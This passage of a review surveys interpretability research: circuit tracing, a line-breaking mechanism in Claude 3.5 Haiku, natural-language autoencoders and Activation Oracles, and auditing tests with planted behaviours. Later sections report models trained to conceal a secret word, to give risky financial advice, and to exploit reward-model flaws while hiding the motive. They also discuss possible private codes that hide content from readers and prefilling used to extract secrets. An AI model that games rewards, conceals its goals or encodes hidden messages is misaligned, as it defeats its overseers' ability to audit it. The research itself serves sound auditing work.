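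Oskin then tested how many components a prediction depends on. Removing a median of 13 changed the predicted token, while removing the same number at random rarely did. He separately searched for a small set that could produce the token with every other component at that position set to zero. A median of eight out of 46,080 was enough. Eight random components did not reproduce the token in any of the 115 predictions he tested, and the eight largest contributors reproduced it in only 7%. In 12 models from other developers, with up to 7 billion parameters, the sets ranged from two to 16 components.

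The search checks at every step whether the model still gives the known answer, so it shows that a small set exists but cannot be used to predict which token the model will choose. Searches from different starting points often found different sets, and about a fifth of the pairs of sets had no component in common. The eight components also do not work alone, because the model runs as usual at all other positions in the text, and most of the input to the neurons in the set comes from outside it.

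Arora and colleagues also trace neurons, but look for a circuit that works across many sentences. Llama 3.1 8B needed about 200 MLP neurons to choose between singular and plural verbs, with all the others held at their average values. The same task took about as many SAE features, which, unlike neurons, leave some reconstruction error. Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons much less useful than transcoder features. Arora and colleagues reply that this comparison selected neurons by how active they were, not by how much they contributed to the answer.

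Using the model's own units avoids the errors that a second model introduces, but researchers still have to work out what each unit represents. Arora and colleagues relied on descriptions written by a language model, and they consider their larger circuits too complex for a person to interpret easily. Oskin's method can name what close to half of a model's components write, but not the rest.

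## A case traced in detail: deciding where to break a line

Emails, source code and court rulings often have a fixed line width, and a model that continues such a text has to break each line in the right place. Its input includes neither the width nor the number of characters so far, because each token reaches the model as an arbitrary number that doesn't encode its spelling. The model has to learn how long each token is, add up the lengths, infer the width from earlier lines and check whether the next word still fits. Anthropic's researchers found the character count using features and attribution graphs, but in a separate project the J-lens showed no sign of it while the model was breaking lines.

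### The count in the J-lens readout

For *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 eleven short passages with fixed line widths. They set three tasks: continue the passage, state a line's character count, and give the first letter of that count. They then repeated each task while swapping the J-lens vectors for the numbers 40 to 49 with those for 60 to 69 at every token position. One passage gave these results:

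| Task | Number tokens in the readout | Normal response | Response after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | None | Breaks the line at about the right column | Same break |
| State the count | At 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the count | At more than 20 positions | F | S |

The other passages followed the same pattern, and the model did all three tasks correctly on nearly every trial. Numbers appeared most often in the readout for the first-letter question, although the model never outputs a number there. It has to hold "forty-six" long enough to work out its first letter. The swap is approximate, since an exact one would have turned 46 into 66.

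The unchanged line break is weaker evidence than it looks, because there is almost nothing to swap if neither vector is active. But the other two tasks do rule out the explanation that the number vectors are poor. Number-word swaps had failed in another experiment, but here the vectors controlled the answer whenever the model had to report the count or reason with it.

The count can also enter the readout when the model isn't asked a question about it. When the researchers told the model to count silently while reading, "forty" appeared after a line of 40 characters, alongside near misses such as 39, 41 and "fifty". The count in the readout is unreliable. In Opus 4.5, a larger model, 14% to 56% of the top-ranked number tokens matched the true width, depending on the wording of the instruction. The researchers have not identified the mechanism that brings the count into J-space.

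### Ten features for one count

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues had already traced line breaking in Claude 3.5 Haiku in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025). They at first used only probes and interventions, and made little progress. They were looking for the character count along a single direction, had not thought to separate it from the line width, and did not expect the model to store the width only on newline tokens.

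The researchers identified the relevant quantities from an attribution graph for one prompt. The prompt's lines are up to 50 characters long, and its unfinished last line has 42 characters and ends in "called". The next word is "aluminum", which needs ten characters including the space before it and the full stop after it. Only eight remain, so Haiku predicts a newline, with a probability of 0.79. In the graph, features for the width of the previous line and the position in the current line activate features for the distance to the end of the line. These distance features and features for the planned word "aluminum" together activate features that predict a newline.

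The features came from a 10-million-entry crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that learns one dictionary for several layers. Two position features were active on "called", one for character counts of about 35 to 55 and the other for about 45 to 65. To find the rest, Gurnee and colleagues rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged every feature's activation at each count. Ten features rose and fell smoothly as the count increased. Their ranges overlap, so about two are active at a time, and the ranges widen at higher counts. The relative strength of two neighbouring features, rather than any single feature, gives the approximate count.

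### The curve behind the features

This pattern suggested that the features were approximating something continuous. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations at an early layer for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variance among these averages. The averages lay in order along a twisting curve, rather like a helix. The ten features correspond to points on the curve, and mixtures of neighbouring features approximate the curve between those points, with slight kinks near them.

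The curve is easy to mistake for a straight line, because a linear probe after the second layer predicts the count with an R² of 0.985. On a straight line, 150 distinguishable counts would require either very long vectors or very small gaps between neighbouring counts. A curve in several dimensions can separate neighbouring counts while keeping the vectors about equally long.

A curve also makes it possible to compare two counts. Suppose the model places each count c on a circle, at the point u(c) = (cos ωc, sin ωc). Let R be a rotation that moves every count forward by ε characters. For a line of width k that holds i characters so far, the inner product is

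$$u(k)^{\top} R\,u(i) = \cos\big(\omega(k - i - \varepsilon)\big)$$

The score is largest when exactly ε characters remain, whatever the line width. With ω at 2 degrees and ε at 5, the score is 1 for 45 characters in a 50-character line and for 95 in a 100-character line, but 0.34 for 60 characters in a 100-character line. If the model stored the character count and the line width as distances along a line, the comparison would multiply them. The 100-character line with 60 characters would then score 60 × 100 = 6,000, and the 50-character line with 45 would score 45 × 50 = 2,250, so the first line would score higher even though it has more room left.

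Haiku's curve is more complicated than a circle. As two character counts get further apart, their vectors first come to point in partly opposite directions, then become similar again. Gurnee and colleagues reproduced this ripple by compressing an idealised circle of 150 vectors into five dimensions, so it probably results from the limited number of dimensions rather than anything specific to characters.

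To test whether Haiku uses the curve, they changed the apparent count at the end of the "aluminum" prompt. If μ_c is the average activation at count c, the intervention is

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

The researchers applied this intervention to the last two tokens at three early layers. Changing only the part inside the six dimensions was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line, which shows that the count controls the break. In another test, they removed the main dimensions of the curve from one early layer. Haiku's predictions became much worse where the next token was a newline and hardly changed elsewhere, which shows that these dimensions affect little else.

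### Building the count and comparing it with the width

The character count comes mainly from attention heads, which affect it about four times as much as the MLP blocks do. Each of the important heads in the first layer attends to the previous newline for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens, so whether it still attends to the newline roughly indicates how many tokens the line has so far. For example, one head attends to the newline for about four tokens, during which it writes a count of 5 to 20 characters. After that it writes a count near 40, and adjusts it down if the recent tokens are short and up if they are long. Five such heads together predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and adding heads from the second layer raises this to 0.97.

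Other heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, compare the count with the line width. The current token carries the count and the previous newline carries the width, each on its own curve. In the residual stream, the directions for count and width are only weakly aligned, with a cosine of at most about 0.25. A boundary head's query and key matrices rotate one curve onto the other, so that the cosine rises to nearly 1 when the width is slightly larger than the count. The head therefore attends to the newline when the line is almost full. A randomly chosen head in the same layer showed almost no alignment.

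One boundary head isn't enough to determine how many characters remain, because a single head can give about the same output with 5 characters remaining as with 17. Other heads rotate the curve by different amounts, and their outputs differ where this head's are similar, so the sum of the heads' outputs is distinct for each distance. That sum lies mostly in two dimensions. Replacing its value in those dimensions, as in the count experiment, again changed whether Haiku predicted a newline.

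Gurnee and colleagues also used the mechanism to predict a mistake. Some of the counting heads sometimes attend to the characters "@@" instead of the previous newline, because "@@" can mark a place where the count should restart in files that record code changes. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt, with the line length unchanged, drew the heads' attention away from the previous newline and disrupted the prediction of the next one. Most of the 180 two-character strings tested left a newline as the most likely next token. The few that badly disrupted the prediction were mostly code symbols, and strings that drew more attention away from the previous newline tended to have larger effects. This is good evidence for the mechanism because "@@" would have been hard to think of without knowing what the heads do, although an inserted string may also affect the model in other ways.

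The same trick caused errors when Haiku was asked to compare the lengths of two lines, so its automatic line breaking and its answers about length probably use the same early count. This fits the J-lens results, in which Sonnet 4.5 could bring the count into J-space when asked.

### The decision to break

Late in the network, Haiku combines the number of characters remaining with the length of the next word. The most influential feature in the graph is active when the next word would overrun the line. It raises the score of the newline and lowers the score of "aluminum". Its two largest inputs are a feature for outputting "aluminum" and a feature for being near the end of the line. Other features suppress the newline when the word just fits.

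About 90% of the way through the network, the vectors for characters remaining and for word length lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces. An activation can therefore represent both numbers separately, and a plane can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. Using this plane to predict line breaks in real text gave an AUC of 0.91, where chance is 0.5. Some of the errors occur because Haiku predicted a different word.

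The evidence for this step is weaker than for the count, since it shows that the decision could be made with a plane but not that the model makes it that way. Gurnee and colleagues say the full mechanism must be more complicated, because it also has to handle words of several tokens. Haiku does not appear to add up the probabilities of all the words too long for the line and transfer the total to the newline.

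### The cost of splitting a curve into features

The features gave a correct but unnecessarily complicated account of the computation. Ten features represented a single number, the character count, and the line width, the characters remaining and the word length each had its own family of features. If the count and the width have ten features each, describing a boundary head takes up to 100 pairwise connections, while the geometric description needs two curves and a rotation. Gurnee and colleagues call the difference a "complexity tax".

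Some features also split further. Three cover about the same range, roughly 20 to 45 characters, but one is active at all line widths, another mainly on wide lines and the third mainly near the end of a line. Dictionaries of three sizes learned features with very similar ranges, although a larger dictionary could in principle have divided the curve into ever narrower pieces. This is better agreement than SAEs often show.

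Labels were little help in recognising a family of features. Dozens of features seemed vaguely related to newlines, and the passages that activated them did not show how they differed. Their roles became clear only when the researchers plotted each feature against the true count in the rewrapped text. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) reports the same problem with published SAEs, whose automatic labels often sounded plausible but missed the features' role in tracking position.

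Going from features to a curve took a lot of manual work. The researchers had to suspect that the features belonged together, guess which quantity they shared, and build a dataset in which they knew its value at every token. No method in the study automates this. For the parts of the computation involving meaning, such as choosing "aluminum", the researchers relied on features alone.

### Two studies, two models

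The interventions show that a curved representation of the count causes line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The J-lens experiment found no role for number tokens in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Neither study measured how much of Haiku's curve lies in J-space or looked for the curve in Sonnet.

Results from other models make it plausible that Sonnet counts in a similar way. T-Tech found position information in Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia models, mostly along smooth, ordered curves. It also found SAE features that peak at particular positions in the line. The ability to predict newlines does not depend on model size alone. Pythia-410m predicted 63.8% of newlines correctly, while the much larger GPT-2 XL predicted 19.7%. T-Tech attributes the gap to differences in training text.

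The details differ from Haiku's. Three dimensions captured most of the variance in nearly all of these models, and the signal was strongest after the first two layers, for example at layer 5 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 11 in Gemma 2 9B. T-Tech used probes without interventions and wrapped every text at 150 characters. With a single width, the character count and the characters remaining add up to about 150, so a probe for the count may be detecting the characters remaining, or the reverse.

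The depth of the computation may also limit what we can conclude from the J-lens result. Haiku builds the count in its first two layers and detects the approaching end of the line about a third of the way through its layers. J-lens readouts are mostly noise up to about that depth, so if Sonnet counts at a similar depth, the lens would miss the count in the early layers in any case.

In later layers, the break depends on the number of characters remaining, which the experiment hardly tested. The swap affected only the vectors for numbers in the forties and sixties, and the tally covered only two-digit numbers and number words, so it would have missed the digit "8". A lens could plausibly show both "aluminum" and the newline near the output, since the model might output either next, but it would not show the comparison that leads the model to choose the newline.

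Line breaking also suited the method unusually well. Gurnee and colleagues found a strikingly clean mechanism, and suggest that this may be because the model does the task so well. A short script can label every token with its true count, and those labels let the researchers average the activations and see the curve. Without labels, as with a quantity nobody has thought to measure, researchers would have only separate features.

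## Natural-language autoencoders: describing an activation in prose

A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in sentences instead of features, and it doesn't need labels for what the activation contains. One language model writes a few short paragraphs describing the activation, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the better the description scores. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced the method at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* and applied it to three Claude models. Slava Chalnev independently arrived at nearly the same design in *Cycle consistent activation oracles*.

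### Training the two models

Both models start as copies of the model under study, the target model. The first, the activation verbalizer, turns an activation into text. The researchers prompt it to write four or five snippets describing a vector, and the prompt includes a special placeholder token. They replace the placeholder's vector with the activation, so the verbalizer processes the activation as if it were a word in the prompt. The verbalizer receives nothing else from the original text.

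The activation usually comes from a layer about two thirds of the way through the target model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rescale it to length 1, then multiply it by a constant, which in the open models makes it much longer than a typical token vector. They suspect that a long vector passes through the verbalizer's early layers almost unchanged and so reaches the layers that can use it.

The second model, the activation reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It processes the description inside a fixed prompt, and a learned affine map turns its activation at the last token into a guess at the original. If h is the activation, z the description, AV the verbalizer and AR the reconstructor, training minimises

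$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{AV}(\cdot \mid h)}\big[\,\lVert h - \text{AR}(z)\rVert_2^2\,\big]$$

and the score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), where h̄ is the mean activation:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h \lVert h - \bar h\rVert_2^2}$$

Always guessing the mean gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. Suppose the activations have length 1 and their mean has length 0.6. Their average squared distance from the mean is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64, so an average squared error of 0.16 gives an FVE of 0.75. If the reconstructions also have length 1, this error corresponds to an average cosine similarity of 0.92. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, points out that the rescaling discards the activation's length and that the loss compares each reconstruction only with its own target.

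If the verbalizer starts as a plain copy of the target model, it writes nonsense, because it has never processed a middle-layer activation in place of a token. The researchers therefore begin with a supervised warm start. They cut off ordinary texts at random points and record the activation at the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 then lists the four or five features most useful to a language model for predicting what comes next. Opus is given the text but not the activation, so its lists are guesses. The verbalizer learns to produce the list from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

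Reinforcement learning then improves the verbalizer with the reward

$$r(h, z) = -\lVert h - \text{AR}(z)\rVert_2^2$$

For the open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use an algorithm called GRPO, which compares several descriptions of the same activation. If four descriptions have errors of 0.20, 0.24, 0.26 and 0.30, their average is 0.25, so training makes the first two more likely and the last two less likely. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions by ordinary regression. The actual reward uses the logarithm of the error, although informal experiments suggest that the descriptions are better written without the logarithm.

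Nothing in this reward requires readable text, and two language models could settle on a private code. Training therefore also subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the verbalizer's earlier way of writing:

$$\max_{\text{AV}}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(h,z)\big] - \beta\, \text{KL}\big(\text{AV} \,\Vert\, \text{AV}_0\big)$$

The KL divergence is zero when each text has the same probability under both verbalizers, and it grows as those probabilities move apart. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) uses a later version in which AV₀ is the verbalizer at the start of the run and β is 0.01.

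The NLAs' FVE rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling of training steps, reaching 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs produced garbled text even as their FVE rose. To look for a hidden code in the finished NLAs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly each time, so the reconstructor mostly depends on the ordinary meaning of the text. Denamganaï later found private conventions in the released NLA for Gemma 3 12B, but not in the one for Qwen2.5 7B.

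### What a sentence can express

An NLA's description can state how two concepts are related. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a system prompt with a formula that rewarded even numbers, then asked it for an odd number. The NLA's descriptions mentioned that even numbers were rewarded. A list of tokens could contain "even" and "reward", but it could not show whether even numbers earn a reward or a penalty.

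A description can also express a concept in any number of words, without a vocabulary chosen in advance. The oracle lens produces phrases too, but it adds their directions together. The reconstructor processes the text as a whole, so word order and negation can affect its output.

The NLA's target is also the whole activation. In the Claude models, J-lens vectors account for at most about a tenth of the variance, so an NLA with an FVE of 0.7 probably gets most of its score from outside J-space. But the description need not mention everything the reconstructor recovers. The reconstructor is a copy of the target model, so if a description quotes the last word of the input, the reconstructor can process that word and recreate much of what the target computes there, including grammar the description never mentions. A description can therefore identify an activation without explaining it (*Natural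 Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026).

### Content outside J-space, or the topic and the next word

*Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, a LessWrong post about an NLA for Qwen 3.6 27B, divides the reconstruction score (FVE) into parts inside and outside J-space. Reinforcement learning raised the overall FVE from 0.185 to 0.413, and about 95% of the gain was outside J-space. Before this training began, the part inside J-space was already close to the best it would reach.

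This result concerns the rebuilt activation and doesn't show which words carried the information. In the post's test of this, 400 descriptions were rewritten in two ways and passed through the unchanged reconstructor. Replacing the names, numbers and quotations with others of the same kind lowered the FVE by 0.219 on average, while replacing the topics and styles but keeping the specifics lowered it by only 0.072. In one description, swaps such as Bing Maps to Stripe Payment and Redmond to Austin lowered it by 0.89. Yet a language model judged about 90% of the specific claims to be unsupported by the original text. Information from outside J-space evidently passed through the descriptions, but largely in details that would mislead a reader who took them literally.

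*Models are blind outside the J space* reports a more direct experiment. It builds vectors for concepts such as "secrecy" and "elephants" in Llama 3.3 70B and uses a J-lens to split each into a part inside J-space and a part outside. It concludes that the models are blind to the outside part but NLAs are not. The models' blindness fits with Gurnee and colleagues' finding that Sonnet 4.5 rarely reported the outside part of an injected concept. But the concepts tested have ordinary names, so the experiment tests whether an NLA can recognise a nameable concept from the part outside J-space, not whether it can describe something that has no name, such as a dense feature or a grammatical role.

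The boundary also depends partly on the researcher's choices. In a discussion of J-space lenses, Viswanath reports finding it by trying different ranks and keeping those that gave the cleanest results. A fixed-rank subspace differs from the sparse nonnegative sums that define J-space, and selecting the cleanest results could exaggerate the contrast between inside and outside.

On ordinary text, the open models' descriptions are mostly about the topic and the likely continuation. *Some observations about NLA explanations* used the Gemma 3 12B NLA to generate descriptions for 40,000 random tokens. Almost all the descriptions the author read had three parts: the kind of document and its subject, a quotation from nearby text with a comment, and an account of the last token and what might follow it. Removing the last part damaged reconstruction far more than removing the first two together.

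This format probably comes from the warm start, because the prompt for Opus includes instructions to describe what a model would use to predict the next token and to make the last item about the end of the text. The same author thought the descriptions from the Claude models were better, perhaps because the models are more capable or because Anthropic trained them with a different algorithm.

Hu and Greenblatt (2026), in *Can Activation Verbalizers Surface an Internal Chain of Thought?*, looked for content beyond the text's topic and continuation. They had three open models answer about 900 competition problems without writing out any steps, and used an NLA to describe the activation at the last token before the answer. In one of the best cases, Gemma 3 27B was asked for the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). The description mentioned the slope formula, the intermediate value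 14/7 and the answer, 2.

Most descriptions contained at best fragments of a method among irrelevant numbers. They also reconstructed the activations no better than text that a language model could make up from the problem and the answer. The hints of reasoning may therefore be the verbalizer's own inferences from a rough idea of the problem. But many of the problems were too hard for the models, so there may have been little reasoning to describe.

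Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests show that the text does become more informative during training. They built five tests around information that the activation should contain, such as a user's occupation or gender implied by the context. For all three Claude models, descriptions from later in training led to better answers. Some gains were small, such as the Opus 4.6 NLA's improvement from 83% to 86% on a classification test. The researchers note that a language model with the original text would probably do well on all five, so the tests can compare NLAs but don't show that an NLA reveals anything a reader of the text would miss.

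No published study appears to have measured how much of the autoencoder's descriptions of ordinary activations concerns content outside J-space. Researchers could remove the J-space component from these activations, generate new descriptions, and count how many of the true statements in the original descriptions still appear.

### Editing a description to change a response

An NLA also offers a new kind of intervention. Researchers change some words in the description, reconstruct an activation from each version, and steer the target model along the difference. With α setting the strength, the steps are

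$$\Delta = \text{AR}(z_{\text{edited}}) - \text{AR}(z), \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + \alpha \lVert h\rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Opus 4.6 normally ends the second line with "rabbit", and the descriptions at the line break already mentioned that word. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the descriptions, and steered only at the line break. One completion became "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The edit succeeded about half the time, and some completions were odd.

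Fully replacing the activation with the reconstruction from the edited text did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6. In Haiku 3.5, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse", using an NLA trained at the layer where earlier work had located the planning. The method can therefore depend heavily on which layer is used.

The couplet is limited as evidence because the edited text contains the word "mouse", and the resulting direction may simply promote that word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoided this problem in the experiment with even numbers. With the reward formula in its system prompt, Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number, although the user had asked for an odd one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions of a single token, the formula's closing bracket. Steering along the resulting direction produced odd numbers more often than steering along a random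 vector did. The edit did not ask for odd numbers, so it appears to have changed how the model represented the incentive. But the original behaviour depended on the size of the reward and did not replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

A random vector is also a weak control. Hu and Greenblatt compared edits with vectors taken from other edits. When asked for the smallest n such that 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite, Gemma answered 561 instead of 6. According to the description, the model was looking for a Carmichael number, the smallest of which is 561. When the researchers rewrote the description to mention powers of two and steered with the difference, Gemma answered correctly.

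The corrected answer is little evidence that the description had identified the mistake. Across 65 problems where such an edit seemed possible, a problem's own vector corrected 11 answers, and a vector from another problem chosen at random corrected 10. A disturbance of the right general kind was apparently enough. Experiments with edited text therefore need a control such as a vector from another problem.

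### How often the descriptions are wrong

Anthropic's plain-language summary *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) shows a description that attributes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that did not contain it. To measure how common such errors are, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims from the Opus 4.6 NLA's descriptions and compare them with the original text. According to the Alignment Forum post *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, 64% of claims about themes were correct, compared with 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about details. Most false claims were still related to the text. For example, one description named a particular Korean chronicle when the text was about Korean historical records but did not mention that chronicle.

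Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found two unreliable signs that a claim is true. True claims were more likely than false ones to appear in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim also tended to increase the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, but the pattern was noisy on individual texts. The reconstruction score applies to the whole description, whereas the Concept Lens of Gong and colleagues scores each candidate phrase separately. All these rates are for claims about the input. Claims about what the model is considering have no comparable rate, because nobody has the true answers to check them against.

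Further training left the rate of false claims roughly flat in the Claude NLAs. In the Alignment Forum post's NLA for Qwen2.5 7B, the share of claims that a language model judged true fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end of reinforcement learning.

For the warm start of another NLA, the same researchers told Claude to make every statement in its descriptions false. This NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the normal one, although only 0.7% of its claims were judged true. In most of the false descriptions, Claude still quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may explain much of the result. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of the normal descriptions reached 0.67.

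Training does remove some invented content. When the researchers added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every warm-start description, reinforcement learning eliminated it within 100 steps. The descriptions have a length limit, and a sentence that is the same for every activation uses up space without helping to reconstruct any of them. A false name that varies with the activation can help with reconstruction, so training doesn't penalize it.

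These experiments used one small model and a fifth of the usual number of documents. The Opus 4.6 NLA produced far more true claims despite a lower FVE of 0.61, which is further evidence that FVE does not indicate whether claims are true.

One remedy for confabulation is to reward true claims directly. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* adds a term to the reward for the share of a description's names and numbers that appear in the original text. Over 800 training steps, this share rose from 0.124 to 0.417, while the FVE barely changed. But the new term counts only exact matches, so it also encourages the verbalizer to copy from the text, which the reader already has.

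### Activation Oracles

An NLA chooses what to mention, so a researcher with a particular question may not find the answer in its description. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* presents models that answer questions about an activation, such as what language the text is in. An Activation Oracle is a single fine-tuned copy of the target model, with no reconstructor. In the version that Denamganaï describes, the prompt contains the question and a placeholder, and the activation enters after the second layer. If r is the residual stream at the placeholder, it becomes

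$$r_{\text{new}} = r + \lVert r\rVert \frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

The added vector therefore has the same length as r. The model trains on answering questions with known answers, such as questions about a hidden system prompt, and on predicting the tokens just before or after the activation.

The question makes an oracle more convenient to use, but it also hints at the answer. An oracle asked whether a model represents its user as Russian can give a plausible answer without using the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question shifted their oracles' scores by up to 10% in either direction. When asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one oracle invented an explanation about memorable brand names. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that oracles often give answers too vague to be wrong, and give confident but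 false ones when pressed for details. It also attributes many apparent successes to "text inversion", in which the oracle recovers the nearby text and paraphrases it. *Building Better Activation Oracles* changes the training data to make this shortcut less useful, with modest improvements.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether NLA training teaches a general ability to interpret activations by training Opus 4.6 verbalizers on questions to make them oracles. These oracles did better than plain Opus 4.6 trained on the same questions. But more reinforcement learning did not consistently help, and a simpler preparation, which trains the model to reproduce the tokens before an activation, was often competitive and took less compute. Much of the benefit may therefore come from learning to recover text.

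### Cost and transparency compared with SAEs

Raising the FVE of the Gemma 3 27B NLA from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 graphics processors, or about 576 processor-hours, not counting the warm start. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE in about 12 hours on a single processor, though for a much smaller model. The difference in compute is even greater in use, because an SAE needs only a few matrix operations per activation, while an NLA generates about 500 tokens. Describing every activation in a 10,000-token transcript would mean generating about five million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider longer transcripts impractical.

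An NLA's output needs no labelling, and it can even supply labels for SAE features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a Neuronpedia post, Lin and Chanin (2026) gave a verbalizer SAE feature directions instead of activations and got passable descriptions for some of the features. They do not know why this sometimes works.

An SAE feature also has a simple relation to the activation, whereas an NLA's description is written by a full language model, the verbalizer. The verbalizer may add conclusions that the activation does not contain, and nobody can tell which part of the activation led to a given sentence. An NLA does not show how a computation works either. Its description might include the fact that a line is nearly full, but it could not reveal the curves for character count and line width or the attention head that rotates one onto the other.

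### Changes to the training recipe

Bazzani and Mossing tested several improvements on Qwen3 8B. Their baseline NLA used layer 24, but its descriptions included a concept injected at layer 12 more reliably when it was given an activation from layer 12 or 18. They therefore trained a verbalizer on activations from layers 8 to 35 together, but the reconstructor still rebuilt only layer 24. This NLA was more sensitive to injected concepts and did about as well or better on the other tests. Adding an attention layer that summarises earlier positions helped it identify when a book was written and changed little else.

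They also reduced false claims by adding 50 steps after the main training, in which a language model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. Accuracy improved substantially, and the only clear drawback was a partial loss of sensitivity to injected concepts. When they instead applied the same kind of supervision throughout training, the verbalizer avoided errors by becoming vague. For an announcement from a Korean language programme, for example, it mentioned an event involving "Korean language or cultural participation".

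To make long transcripts cheaper, Bazzani and Mossing averaged the activations over a window of w tokens and had the NLA describe the average:

$$\bar h^{(w)}(t) = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{i=0}^{w-1} \frac{h(t-i)}{\lVert h(t-i)\rVert}$$

Averaging over a window of 64 tokens shrinks content at a single position to one sixty-fourth of its size. Content present at every position keeps its full size, and unrelated details tend to cancel. The best window therefore depends on how widely the content is spread. Training on averages of up to 256 tokens made the NLA better at describing wide windows.

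The verbalizer copied more of the text when it received 12 consecutive activations. Its longest copied passages averaged 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for the baseline. A reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, reached an FVE of 0.64, while the NLA reached about 0.8. An NLA can therefore achieve most of that score by quoting the text. The copying did not noticeably lower the NLA's scores on most of the other tests.

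All the test scores rose during the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. After that, the NLAs kept getting better at reporting injected concepts but got worse at describing plausible methods for mathematics problems and at identifying a book's period, even though reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the NLAs may replace useful information with information that helps more with reconstruction. A squared error would produce this effect because it rewards recovering whatever varies most, even if that has little influence on the response.

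### Descriptions of composed vectors

If the verbalizer interprets directions in the activation, adding and subtracting activations should change its descriptions accordingly. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this with word analogies on the released NLAs for four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For "man is to king as woman is to queen", they recorded activations for the first three words and computed

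$$v = h(\text{king}) - h(\text{man}) + h(\text{woman})$$

The verbalizer then described v, a vector that no text had produced. Across about 30,000 combinations, the descriptions mentioned the target word ("queen" in this example) in 80–87% of cases, depending on the model. They mentioned the word in the place of "king" in 27–34% of cases and the word in the place of "woman" in 45–78%, but they almost never mentioned the subtracted word.

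Two checks suggest that the verbalizer did not just start from one of the added words and drift to an associated one. Descriptions that contained neither added word mentioned the target even more often, in 91–95% of cases. Where the activation for the word in the "woman" position never evoked the target on its own, the composed vector still evoked it in 77–82% of cases.

The verbalizer therefore responds to the sign of a component as well as its presence. Guessing from the general topic would not explain this, because the subtracted word usually belongs to the same topic as the others. But the analogies use common words and familiar relations, such as countries and their capitals, so the experiment doesn't show that an NLA can describe unfamiliar or unnamed combinations.

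The NLAs also worked on lightly fine-tuned versions of their models, usually with little loss in reconstruction. The loss was larger for versions of Llama 3.3 70B trained to conceal a secret word, where FVE fell by 0.24 to 0.39 on prompts about the secret. The original NLA was unusable on a Qwen model with extensive further training on code.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues then described the difference between a fine-tuned model's activation and the original model's. For a model trained to give risky financial advice, one description opened with "Blog-style article tone" and mentioned financial advice only in passing. Nearly all the descriptions had openings of this kind, but only some mentioned the subject of the fine-tuning. The language model judging them took the repeated openings for the main finding and usually missed the harmful behaviour.

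## Tests in which the right answer is known

Blasi Núñez and colleagues could tell that the NLA's descriptions had missed the risky financial advice because other researchers had trained the model to give it. Researchers call a model with a deliberately planted behaviour a model organism. They can count how often an investigator finds the planted behaviour with and without the tool, whereas nobody can say how much a tool has missed on an ordinary model.

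The natural baseline is an investigator who can only send the model text and read its output. Two examples of such black-box methods are prefilling and user persona sampling. In prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. In user persona sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply, since training to keep a secret may affect only the assistant's side of a conversation. If black-box methods find the behaviour as often as methods that use the model's activations, access to the activations has added nothing.

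### The hidden-objective game

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes the best-known test, which was set up at Anthropic. The researchers trained a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit flaws in reward models, which score responses during training as a stand-in for human judges. A language model can learn to get high scores by behaving in ways that no person wants. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about a University of Oxford study that lists 52 such flaws. According to the documents, for example, reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the 52 preferences and to conceal why. To succeed, an investigator has to discover both the odd habits and the motive behind them.

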